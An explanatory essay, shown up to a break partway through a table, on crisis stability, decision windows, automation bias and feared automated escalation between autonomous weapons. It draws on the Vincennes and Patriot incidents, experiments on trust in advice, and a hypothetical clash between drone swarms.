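# Crisis stability and escalation control under autonomous weapons

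## What are crisis stability and escalation control, and what do autonomous weapons change?

Crisis stability is high when neither side in an international crisis has much incentive to attack first or in haste. Escalation control is leaders' ability to limit, pause or reverse a conflict once it has begun to intensify. Both ideas took shape during the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners feared that a confrontation might turn into a nuclear war that neither government wanted. They matter again because several armed forces are building weapons and cyber defences that pick out targets and respond faster than a person can follow. There is no record of interacting machines starting a war. Much of the literature is therefore based on older crises and analogies with civilian software, and most of the rest is based on war games and simulations.

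### Three kinds of stability

A widely used definition of crisis stability comes from *Crisis Stability, Arms Race Stability, and Arms Control Issues*, published in 1985 by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology. The Office was studying whether defences against ballistic missiles would make nuclear war more likely. It defined crisis stability as the extent to which the make-up of the two sides' strategic forces might "reduce incentives" to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. The Office was already concerned about haste, long before the present debate about autonomous weapons. It considered a weapon destabilising if it would add to the incentive to attack in a crisis, particularly to attack "before there is much time to collect reliable information" and weigh the options.

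The Office's reasoning fits into one inequality. Suppose a leader puts the value $W$ on a crisis that ends without war, $F$ on a war in which his side strikes first, and $S$ on a war in which the other side does. If he waits, he runs a risk $p$ that the other side attacks. Striking first looks better to him once

$$p > \frac{W-F}{W-S}$$

Suppose peace has a value of 0 and being struck first has a value of −100. If striking first barely helps ($F$ = −95), a leader gains by pre-empting only when he is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If striking first spares him most of the damage ($F$ = −40), he gains whenever he is more than 40 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, and real leaders would be guessing at all of them, but they illustrate the Office's point that the incentive to strike first grows as the hope of avoiding war shrinks and as the gap between striking first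 and striking second widens. Narrowing the gap on both sides reduces each leader's incentive directly and also lowers $p$, because each has less reason to fear that the other will strike first.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, narrows it. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find provide this capability. Large numbers of accurate missiles with several warheads each widen it, because they threaten the other side's retaliatory forces. Defences can also destabilise. The Office described two space-based missile shields, each vulnerable only to the other. Whichever side fired first might largely disarm its opponent, so both would feel pressure to use their shield before losing it.

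Arms-race stability depends on whether, and how fast, one side's deployments provoke deployments by the other, which is a slower process than escalation in a crisis. Arms-race stability and crisis stability affect each other. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) write that the arms race produced the multiple-warhead missile, which made crises more dangerous, and that fear of a first strike encouraged states to buy nuclear submarines. Strategic stability includes both kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) defines a strategically stable relationship as one in which adversaries feel no need to start or escalate a war that they do not intend. War can still happen, but only if one side decides that its core interests require it.

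The 1985 definition covers only nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to conventional forces. The 1990 treaty limiting conventional arms in Europe, which Altmann and Sauer cite, committed its members to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. Stability also competes with other aims. The Office observed that neither superpower built its forces to maximise crisis stability, since each also wanted to be able to fight a war and limit the damage to itself. We should expect the same tension over fast autonomous weapons, which armed forces buy to win engagements.

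### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. The American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder running from minor disagreement to all-out war. Later writers distinguish vertical escalation, which increases the violence, from horizontal escalation, which extends the conflict to new places or means. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, collects incidents that illustrate three ways conflicts escalate.

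Escalation is deliberate when one side takes a step that it knows the other will see as escalation. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israeli air defences shot it down. Israel's leaders judged that shooting it down would not deter further flights, so they chose to bomb the Syrian airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel hit air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened.

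Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side taking it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a missile to shoot down a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. According to the Soufan Center, a research group whose assessment The Forge relies on, Iranian decision-makers thought that shooting down an uncrewed aircraft would not change the situation much. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. Calling this inadvertent escalation depends on an outside assessment of what Iranian commanders expected. If they foresaw a strong reaction, the escalation was deliberate.

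Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken engagement. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter despite conflicting data. Washington called it an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The Forge documents lasting enmity as a result, rather than a new round of fighting, so the case is better evidence of how adversaries interpret accidents than of how accidents widen wars.

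None of these incidents involved an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. Autonomous weapons blur the line between the categories. A commander who releases one intends the release, but if the weapon then attacks something the commander would have spared, the engagement is accidental, even though every component worked as designed. The adversary sees the wreckage and has to guess whether the commander intended the attack.

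### What leaders need in order to stop

According to Altmann and Sauer, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive during the Cold War, and bombers and cruise missiles took several hours. The decision window is the time left for human judgement after subtracting the time needed for detection, communication and weapon flight. That window was short, but long enough for people to check an alarm.

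They also need to know what is happening. American and Soviet warning systems both produced false indications of nuclear attack, one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and another by a training tape that somebody had fed into the system by mistake. When the Soviet system showed incoming American missiles in 1983, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for errors in it. These episodes are good evidence that people can catch machine errors when they have minutes to think. But because there are few of them and all ended well, we can't infer much about how often people will catch such errors.

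Controlling escalation requires forces to obey orders, including orders to stop. Trump could cancel the 2019 strike on Iran because his order still reached forces that would act on it. Advocates of autonomous weapons like that they need no radio link, since an enemy can jam or hijack a link and signaling an operator takes time. But if the owner cannot contact a weapon, the owner cannot recall it.

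A leader who wants to stop escalating has to tell the other side, and has to explain a mistake before the other side responds to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline for this purpose after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

Finally, both sides need a point at which they can stop escalating. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke wrote about "salient limits", thresholds that adversaries recognise without negotiating them. Smoke thought that a useful limit is discrete, objective and understood by both sides. A border can be such a limit, and so can the difference between a conventional and a nuclear weapon. The Global Hawk incident suggests that two governments may not give the same weight to the difference between destroying a drone and killing a pilot, although it also looks like a salient limit.

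### Automatic and autonomous weapons

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its current wording, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. A crude device can therefore qualify, while a very advanced one does not if a person pulls the trigger.

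Taken literally, the definition also covers some older weapons. Warships have long carried defences that identify, track and shoot at incoming missiles on their own, because a crew may have no time to react. Altmann and Sauer call such systems automatic. These systems are mounted on ships or trailers or at fixed sites, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat a pre-programmed routine within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer worry about weapons that would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings, attack many kinds of target, including vehicles with people inside, and perhaps adapt their behaviour as they went.

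Both authors concede that there is a large grey area between the two. In their example, a gun that destroys an incoming missile deprives the attacker of a missile, while a system that automatically returns fire at the launcher may kill the attacker's soldiers. Those deaths could lead to escalation by giving the attacker a reason to respond.

Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, but it is doubtful that this is still true. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a *New York Times* investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software had then picked the specific target, apparently propane tanks. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian commanders and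 outside experts. It concerns one weapon striking a target on the ground, not two automated forces reacting to each other.

Writers usually sort human control into three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor veto an engagement. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

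These phrases are not agreed legal categories, and much depends on whether the operator can in practice intervene before the weapon fires. American policy does not require a human in the loop. The phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, shortly before the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate.

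The definitions are still changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a new definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main international forum, agreed on basic elements of a definition only in September 2026.

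### The claim about machine speed

The argument that autonomous weapons endanger crisis stability grew out of a narrower concern about their operational risks. Paul Scharre examined these risks in a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, including the risk that such weapons might attack their own side faster than anybody could intervene. Altmann and Sauer extended that concern to questions of war and peace, with a scenario in which two swarms face each other in a crisis. Horowitz took up the question in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. In a talk of the same name, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on two features of the weapons, greater operational speed and less human control.

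The authors come to it from different positions. Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising Directive 3000.09. Put together, their concerns make a claim in three parts:

1. Machine speed shortens judgement. When a few seconds' delay can lose the engagement, commanders hand the response to software, and the decision window shrinks or closes.
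2. Automated responses feed on each other. Each side's software reacts to what the other side's has just done. The strength of one side's response, divided by the strength of the act that triggered it, is its response gain. If the gains are high enough, a small incident could grow into a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or escalate before people can intervene. The name comes from stock-market flash crashes.
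3. Both effects make attacking early more attractive. A leader who expects no time to think later, and who fears that the first salvo will settle the matter, has more reason to fire it.

One part of the argument can be true while another is false. Fast weapons might shorten the time for decisions without setting off a spiral of escalation, if their programmers made them slow to retaliate. Or a spiral might be possible, but fear of it might make leaders more careful about deploying such weapons at all, which would count against the third part. Horowitz (2026) takes that kind of caution seriously in the case of AI and nuclear forces, but thinks there is still too little evidence to settle the question empirically. Altmann and Sauer expect the escalatory mechanism only where both adversaries have autonomous weapons.

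## How much time is left for human judgement, and can people use it?

Of the three parts of the claim about machine speed, the shrinking decision window is the easiest to measure. The window is the time an incoming weapon needs to reach the last point at which the defender can still stop it, minus the time taken by everything other than human judgement.

### The decision window as a subtraction

Suppose a radar detects a missile at distance $D$, and an interceptor has to hit it at distance $R$. The missile flies at speed $v$ and the interceptor at an average speed $u$. If detecting and classifying the missile takes $t_{\text{detect}}$ and passing the news to whoever decides takes $t_{\text{comm}}$, the time left for a person is

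$$T = \frac{D-R}{v} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{comm}} - \frac{R}{u}$$

In a hypothetical example, a warship has a radar 25 metres above the water, and a missile approaches at a height of 4 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28.8 km away, based on a standard approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres, $4.12(\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{4})$. The ship has to hit the missile 5 km away, its interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and the radar needs 8 seconds to track and classify the missile. The captain sits beside the operators, so communication is assumed to take no time.

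| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 28.8 km to 5 km | 79 s | 26 s |
| Detection and classification | −8 s | −8 s |
| Communication | 0 s | 0 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −8 s | −8 s |
| Left for human judgement | 63 s | 10 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision window by 84 per cent, because the total time shrinks while the deductions from it stay the same. In the ten seconds left, the captain could approve a recommendation but would hardly have time to question it. If the captain also needed a senior officer's permission, and asking took ten seconds, no time would remain against the faster missile and 53 seconds would remain against the slower one. A missile travelling at about 1,450 metres per second would leave the captain no time to decide, even without asking permission.

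Leaders warned of a ballistic missile attack work on a different timescale and may still have minutes to decide. Altmann and Sauer put the total flight time at 10 to 30 minutes, but confirming the alarm, reaching the leader and sending out orders use up part of it.

The formula also shows that, in this example, earlier detection adds far more time than faster processing. Software that classified the missile in 2 seconds instead of 8 would add 6 seconds. Putting the radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres would extend the horizon to about 234 km and give the captain nearly four minutes against the faster missile, provided that the radar could pick out so small an object at that distance and the aircraft could pass the track to the ship.

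### Weapon speed and decision speed

A warhead with a 20-minute flight takes 20 minutes to arrive whether a person or a program ordered the launch. Removing people from the decision can shorten only the time a force spends deciding what to do.

The time a person takes to approve a shot matters more when weapons arrive quickly. Suppose approval takes five seconds. If the weapon's flight lasts 20 minutes, removing that step speeds up the exchange by less than half a per cent. But if two armed drones are 100 metres apart and closing at 50 metres per second, they meet in two seconds, before an operator can approve a shot. The delay on the radio link adds to the approval time.

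The time for human judgement is therefore most at risk where weapons reach their targets with little or no delay. Examples include drone swarms fighting at short range and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, whose beams cross 5 km in under 20 microseconds. Electronic jamming and cyber operations can also leave little time, although their timescales vary widely.

A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes more than half an hour to travel between two fleets 600 km apart, however fast the software on either side. This doesn't support Altmann and Sauer's broader expectation that operational speed will dominate in every domain. Even so, the fight at the end of the missile's flight can be very short, as the warship example shows.

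The people who have ten seconds to react usually don't decide whether to go to war. A captain who destroys an incoming missile leaves the government time to think. If the captain, or a program, also fires back at the launcher, the government may have fewer choices by the time it finds out. How far a fast response commits the leaders matters at least as much for crisis stability as how fast it is.

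### Why armed forces hand decisions to machines anyway

In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer, who quote these remarks, take him to mean that the race for speed will inexorably lead to machines with lethal authority. The words they quote are more tentative, and Work added that the Pentagon had not fully figured the problem out.

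The incentive he described has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two air forces each lose five seconds per engagement by requiring human approval. While both require it, neither has an advantage. If one drops the requirement, it shoots first in every close engagement. If both drop it, they are level again, but no human on either side checks the targets. An air force that cares only about winning engagements does better by dropping human approval whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both keep it.

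This reasoning assumes that the air force loses nothing in the engagement itself by dropping human approval, but it may lose a good deal. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of such weapons attacking their own side gives armies a reason to keep people in the chain of decision. Horowitz observes that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities, and expects nuclear states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI.

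These reasons for caution are weaker if each side doubts that the other will stay cautious. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy is a matter of software. An air force could require human approval in training for years and drop the requirement on the first day of a war. Its rival cannot rule that out, and may prepare to do the same. Work's remarks are good evidence of how a senior official thought about this pressure, but they don't show that any competitor has acted on it.

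Faster machines may also give people more time. If software does in minutes what used to take a day, a leader can spend the rest of the day thinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the use of the Maven Smart System, American software that helps staff find and identify targets. With Maven, a team of twenty in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

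So the software did save time. But Kahn and colleagues also describe such systems as a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period, which suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to run a faster campaign. A war a government has already chosen to fight is poor evidence of how it would use extra hours in a crisis it wanted to end. Still, how the time is used depends on commanders rather than the software. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to judge each strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

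Extra minutes would matter most in nuclear warning. Horowitz describes how an algorithm might recognise missile launches sooner than present systems do. Because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks, its developers would have to train it on simulated ones, which makes errors more likely. An adversary or a third party might also hack or deceive it. A government that trusted the algorithm completely might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. An earlier alarm helps only if people use the extra time to check it, and a less reliable alarm would need more checking.

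### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of a person using the available time well. When the Soviet warning system showed an American attack, he correctly reported a malfunction. The flight time of the supposed missiles left at most about half an hour for anybody to decide.

Petrov had time to doubt the machine, and he did. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if he had trusted it. That is plausible, but it goes beyond what is known. Petrov would have reported an attack to his superiors, who would then have had to make their own judgement with less time and a more alarming message.

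### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes* is a harder case for anyone who thinks a person in the loop is enough, because the ship's sensor data were largely correct and people misread them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the encounter from the ship's data tapes and testimony. General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments.

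When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and at one point a full-rudder turn at 30 knots tipped the ship sharply. The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and headed towards the ship. The ship's radar first detected it 47 nautical miles away.

Crist counted 7 minutes and 5 seconds between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, heard of a possible threat only about 4 minutes before that decision, or 3 minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's count. For most of that time, Rogers was watching the gunboats, which he considered more urgent. Crist concluded that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. The warship formula does not include a captain's attention, but on the *Vincennes* Rogers's divided attention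 and the delay in telling him used up more time than anything else.

The ship's computers showed an aircraft climbing steadily, from 2,500 feet at a range of 44 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the ship launched its first missile. The aircraft's transponder, which answers radar queries with an identifying code, sent a civilian-type code throughout. The ship's command system never recorded a military code.

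The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The man responsible for identifying aircraft saw a military code on a separate display, one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. He had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment had kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Fogarty thought that its pilot was probably too busy with the take-off and air traffic control to be listening on the emergency frequency.

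Rogers did try to use the time he had. His air-defence adviser wanted to shoot at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals a fighter would. At the airliner's speed, waiting until 10 miles gave the crew about a minute and a half more. The extra time made matters worse, because the range and altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, a petty officer began reporting that it was coming down. The adviser passed this on as fact without looking at the screen in front of him, which showed it going up.

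Crist thought this last report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have settled the matter, because so little time was left and so much else looked threatening.

The inquiry offered more than one explanation for the false report. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range on his display. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, gives a third explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he received was correct for the American jet, not the airliner.

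How much blame falls on the machine depends on which explanation is right. *The Vicennes incident*, a study based on the inquiry's unclassified data, also examines the confusion of track numbers. Fogarty found that two aircraft never shared the airliner's new number on the data link between the ships, and concluded that no mix-up of that kind had occurred. But this doesn't obviously rule out somebody asking for the airliner by its old number. The inquiry's timeline shows that one operator briefly called up track 4474 about two minutes before the missiles left. That track belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that a crew member later remembered for the airliner. If Cox is right, the petty officer may have read his screen correctly, and the fault lay partly with a system that reassigned a number during a battle.

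A smaller American warship nearby, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, aimed his missile radar at the plane to provoke a reaction and got none. Cox writes that Carlson saw a gradual climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged that it was an airliner. So one crew reached the right answer in the same few minutes, but Carlson didn't tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture than his. His task was easier, however, because the aircraft was not flying at his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

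An automated ship would also have fired if its orders were to shoot at any track labelled "unknown-assumed enemy" that closed to ten miles and ignored warnings. That was the track's first label, before anybody mentioned an F-14. Fogarty did write that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's command system. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. That doesn't match the official record. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

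The equipment could have made the right answer easier to see. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changing that. Crowe added that the Aegis radar's long range normally gives operators more time to gather data and think, but that it could not give Rogers more time to decide so close to an airfield, because a machine "cannot alter distance".

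The inquiry's timings and altitudes are strong evidence because they come mostly from tapes. The crew's memories are weaker evidence. Several men remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, a height it reached while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The judgement that Rogers acted prudently also deserves some caution, because the American military was investigating itself. According to Cox, the version first released to the public did not mention that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters.

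### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the error instead began with the machine and passed to the people. Patriot is an American missile system that defends ground forces against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), describes it as one of the first American tactical systems able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. Its crews can run it in semi-automatic or automatic mode.

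In March and April 2003 Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported. They also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. An assessment for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly forces and called that share unacceptable. The figure matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. With so few engagements, the percentage is a poor guide to how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war, but it led the Army to order a study of how people and machine had worked together.

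Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to go with the automated settings. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded in a summary of its classified report that the system had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from enemy had also performed poorly, and the crews could not combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as calling this long-standing weakness "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had properly fixed it.

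In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The pilot bombed a radar in response, although nobody had fired at the aircraft. This is a small example of how one side's automated behaviour can provoke the other.

Patriot's operators seem to have trusted the machine too much, while the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have paid too little attention to its data. A general rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have made one of the accidents more likely. Checking one specific fact would have helped in both cases. On the *Vincennes*, that fact was the altitude on the adviser's own screen. For Patriot, it was what the aircraft was, which another sensor could have helped establish. Such a check takes some time, but it also takes a crew that does it routinely and equipment that makes it possible.

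### Experiments on automation bias

A handful of accidents is too few to show how often people defer to a machine that is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

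Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted a curve like this, reasoning that people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little overestimate both the technology and their own grasp of it, and people with a lot are more discriminating. Participants also changed their answers more often on harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

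These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI and not automation bias as such. Participants also found the task hard. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing can reasonably take advice, so their choices don't tell us much about a trained operator who has good reason to think the machine is wrong.

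Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to that operator in May 2025, when they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

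Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms more than they over-trust them. This figure is probably misleading. They say they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials in their results are almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them). If they did, a cadet who gave the right answer, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

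Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). The civilians barely reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and in the field it often would be. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. An officer who relies on such a description is relying on the people who did the testing and on the war being similar to the tests.

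The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but we can't be sure that their training was the reason. They were volunteers who earned a little course credit, they took part three years after the civilians, and they had more experience with AI. They were also not under fire. Training in judgement may also make little difference if an army's procedures require operators to accept the machine's recommendations, a possibility that Kahn and colleagues raise and that fits the Patriot accidents.

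Neither experiment tests the job of a human on the loop. Participants always answered first, then saw the advice, and then had an explicit chance to reconsider. A person supervising an autonomous weapon has to notice without a prompt that it is about to attack the wrong thing. Failing to notice is an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure. They also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the same is true of weapons, supervisors will miss a larger share of the mistakes made by the most accurate systems.

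## How can two automated forces escalate each other?

The strategist Richard Smoke described how a cycle of action and reaction gets out of control. As The Forge summarises him, one side crosses a limit without appreciating the full consequences, and the other side's likely reaction crosses further limits. Smoke was thinking of governments, which usually take hours or days to react. The fear is that software controlling autonomous weapons on both sides could go through the same cycle in seconds. The argument for this rests on a scenario, some arithmetic and two episodes from civilian markets.

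### Two swarms and a glint of sunlight

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides believe that war could break out. Each side has a swarm of armed autonomous drones close to the other's. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep control of decisions that can wait a few seconds for a radio message or a few minutes for thought. But at such short range, a side that waited could lose its swarm, so its software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second.

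Their description of what happens next takes only a few lines. If we call the two sides Blue and Red and fill in some details, it might go like this:

1. Sunlight glints off a Red drone. Blue's software classifies the flash as the flame of a rocket.
2. Blue's programmers assumed that a swarm might not survive if it waited for confirmation. The software therefore fires at the Red drones nearest the flash.
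3. Red's software detects an attack, this time a real one, and fires back.
4. Blue's sensors pick up the incoming fire. Blue's software responds with another salvo, and Red's responds to that.

The misread flash is the only error. After it, both programs do what their programmers intended, so an engineer would find no malfunction in Red's swarm. Blue's records would show a rocket launch followed by Blue's reply, while Red's would show an unprovoked attack. Blue could not apologise until someone on its side discovered that the launch never happened, and Red's return fire would make that harder to believe.

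Blue's software could take evasive action instead of firing, but that might not prevent escalation. Altmann and Sauer include sudden, unexpected movements among the false signs of attack, so a swarm that scatters to protect itself could trigger an attack by the other swarm.

Someone could also produce the false sign on purpose. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that specially made inputs can cause a neural network to misidentify false data with high confidence, and they knew of no complete remedy. A third party that wanted Blue and Red to fight might need to fool only one of the swarms.

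This explains how a fight between swarms could begin, but much less about how it would become a war. Altmann and Sauer write that the interaction could carry the two sides from crisis to war, but a war would require a person, or some other software, to extend the fighting beyond the swarms to ships, bases or territory. They also don't estimate how likely any of this is.

### Why neither side can rehearse the encounter

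Blue could fly its swarm against a copy of itself or against a simulation of Red's. Both tests would be useful, but neither would show how Red's actual software behaves. According to Altmann and Sauer, no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and any state that did could change it back within minutes of the inspection. They make this point about policing a ban, but it also applies to testing. Even a perfect stolen copy of Red's code would be reliable only until Red's next update, and if the software learns while it operates, its behaviour may change without an update.

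Altmann and Sauer conclude that armed forces cannot test or train for such interactions, and that nobody can foresee all the possible outcomes. The same is true of most complicated machines. Engineers cannot foresee everything an aircraft will encounter, for example, but they can still limit how sharply its controls respond. An unpredictable exchange of fire might also stop on its own, so unpredictability makes the swarms dangerous only if there is some reason to expect the responses to grow.

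Altmann and Sauer also refer to the theory of "normal accidents" from sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book of that name. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways their designers did not anticipate and are so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Two opposing swarms would in effect form one such system, although nobody designed it as one. The owner of a chemical plant wants the whole plant to be safe and can add slack between its parts, but nobody owns both Blue's swarm and Red's. Each side has a military reason to remove slack, since slack means reacting later than the enemy.

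Perrow's theory implies that accidents would happen if such swarms spent long enough near each other. It doesn't predict how often they would happen or how far any one of them would spread. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that many accidents have raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. That record is encouraging, but it comes from cases where people decided how to respond, which they don't do in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

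### A simple feedback model

A small model shows when responses would grow. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each response equals the last act multiplied by a response gain $g$, and that a new response follows every $\tau$ seconds. If the first act has strength $A_0$, the latest response after $t$ seconds has strength

$$A(t) = A_0\, g^{t/\tau}$$

The table gives the strength of the latest response after 60 seconds without human intervention, as a multiple of the first act.

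| Response gain | One response a second | One response every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
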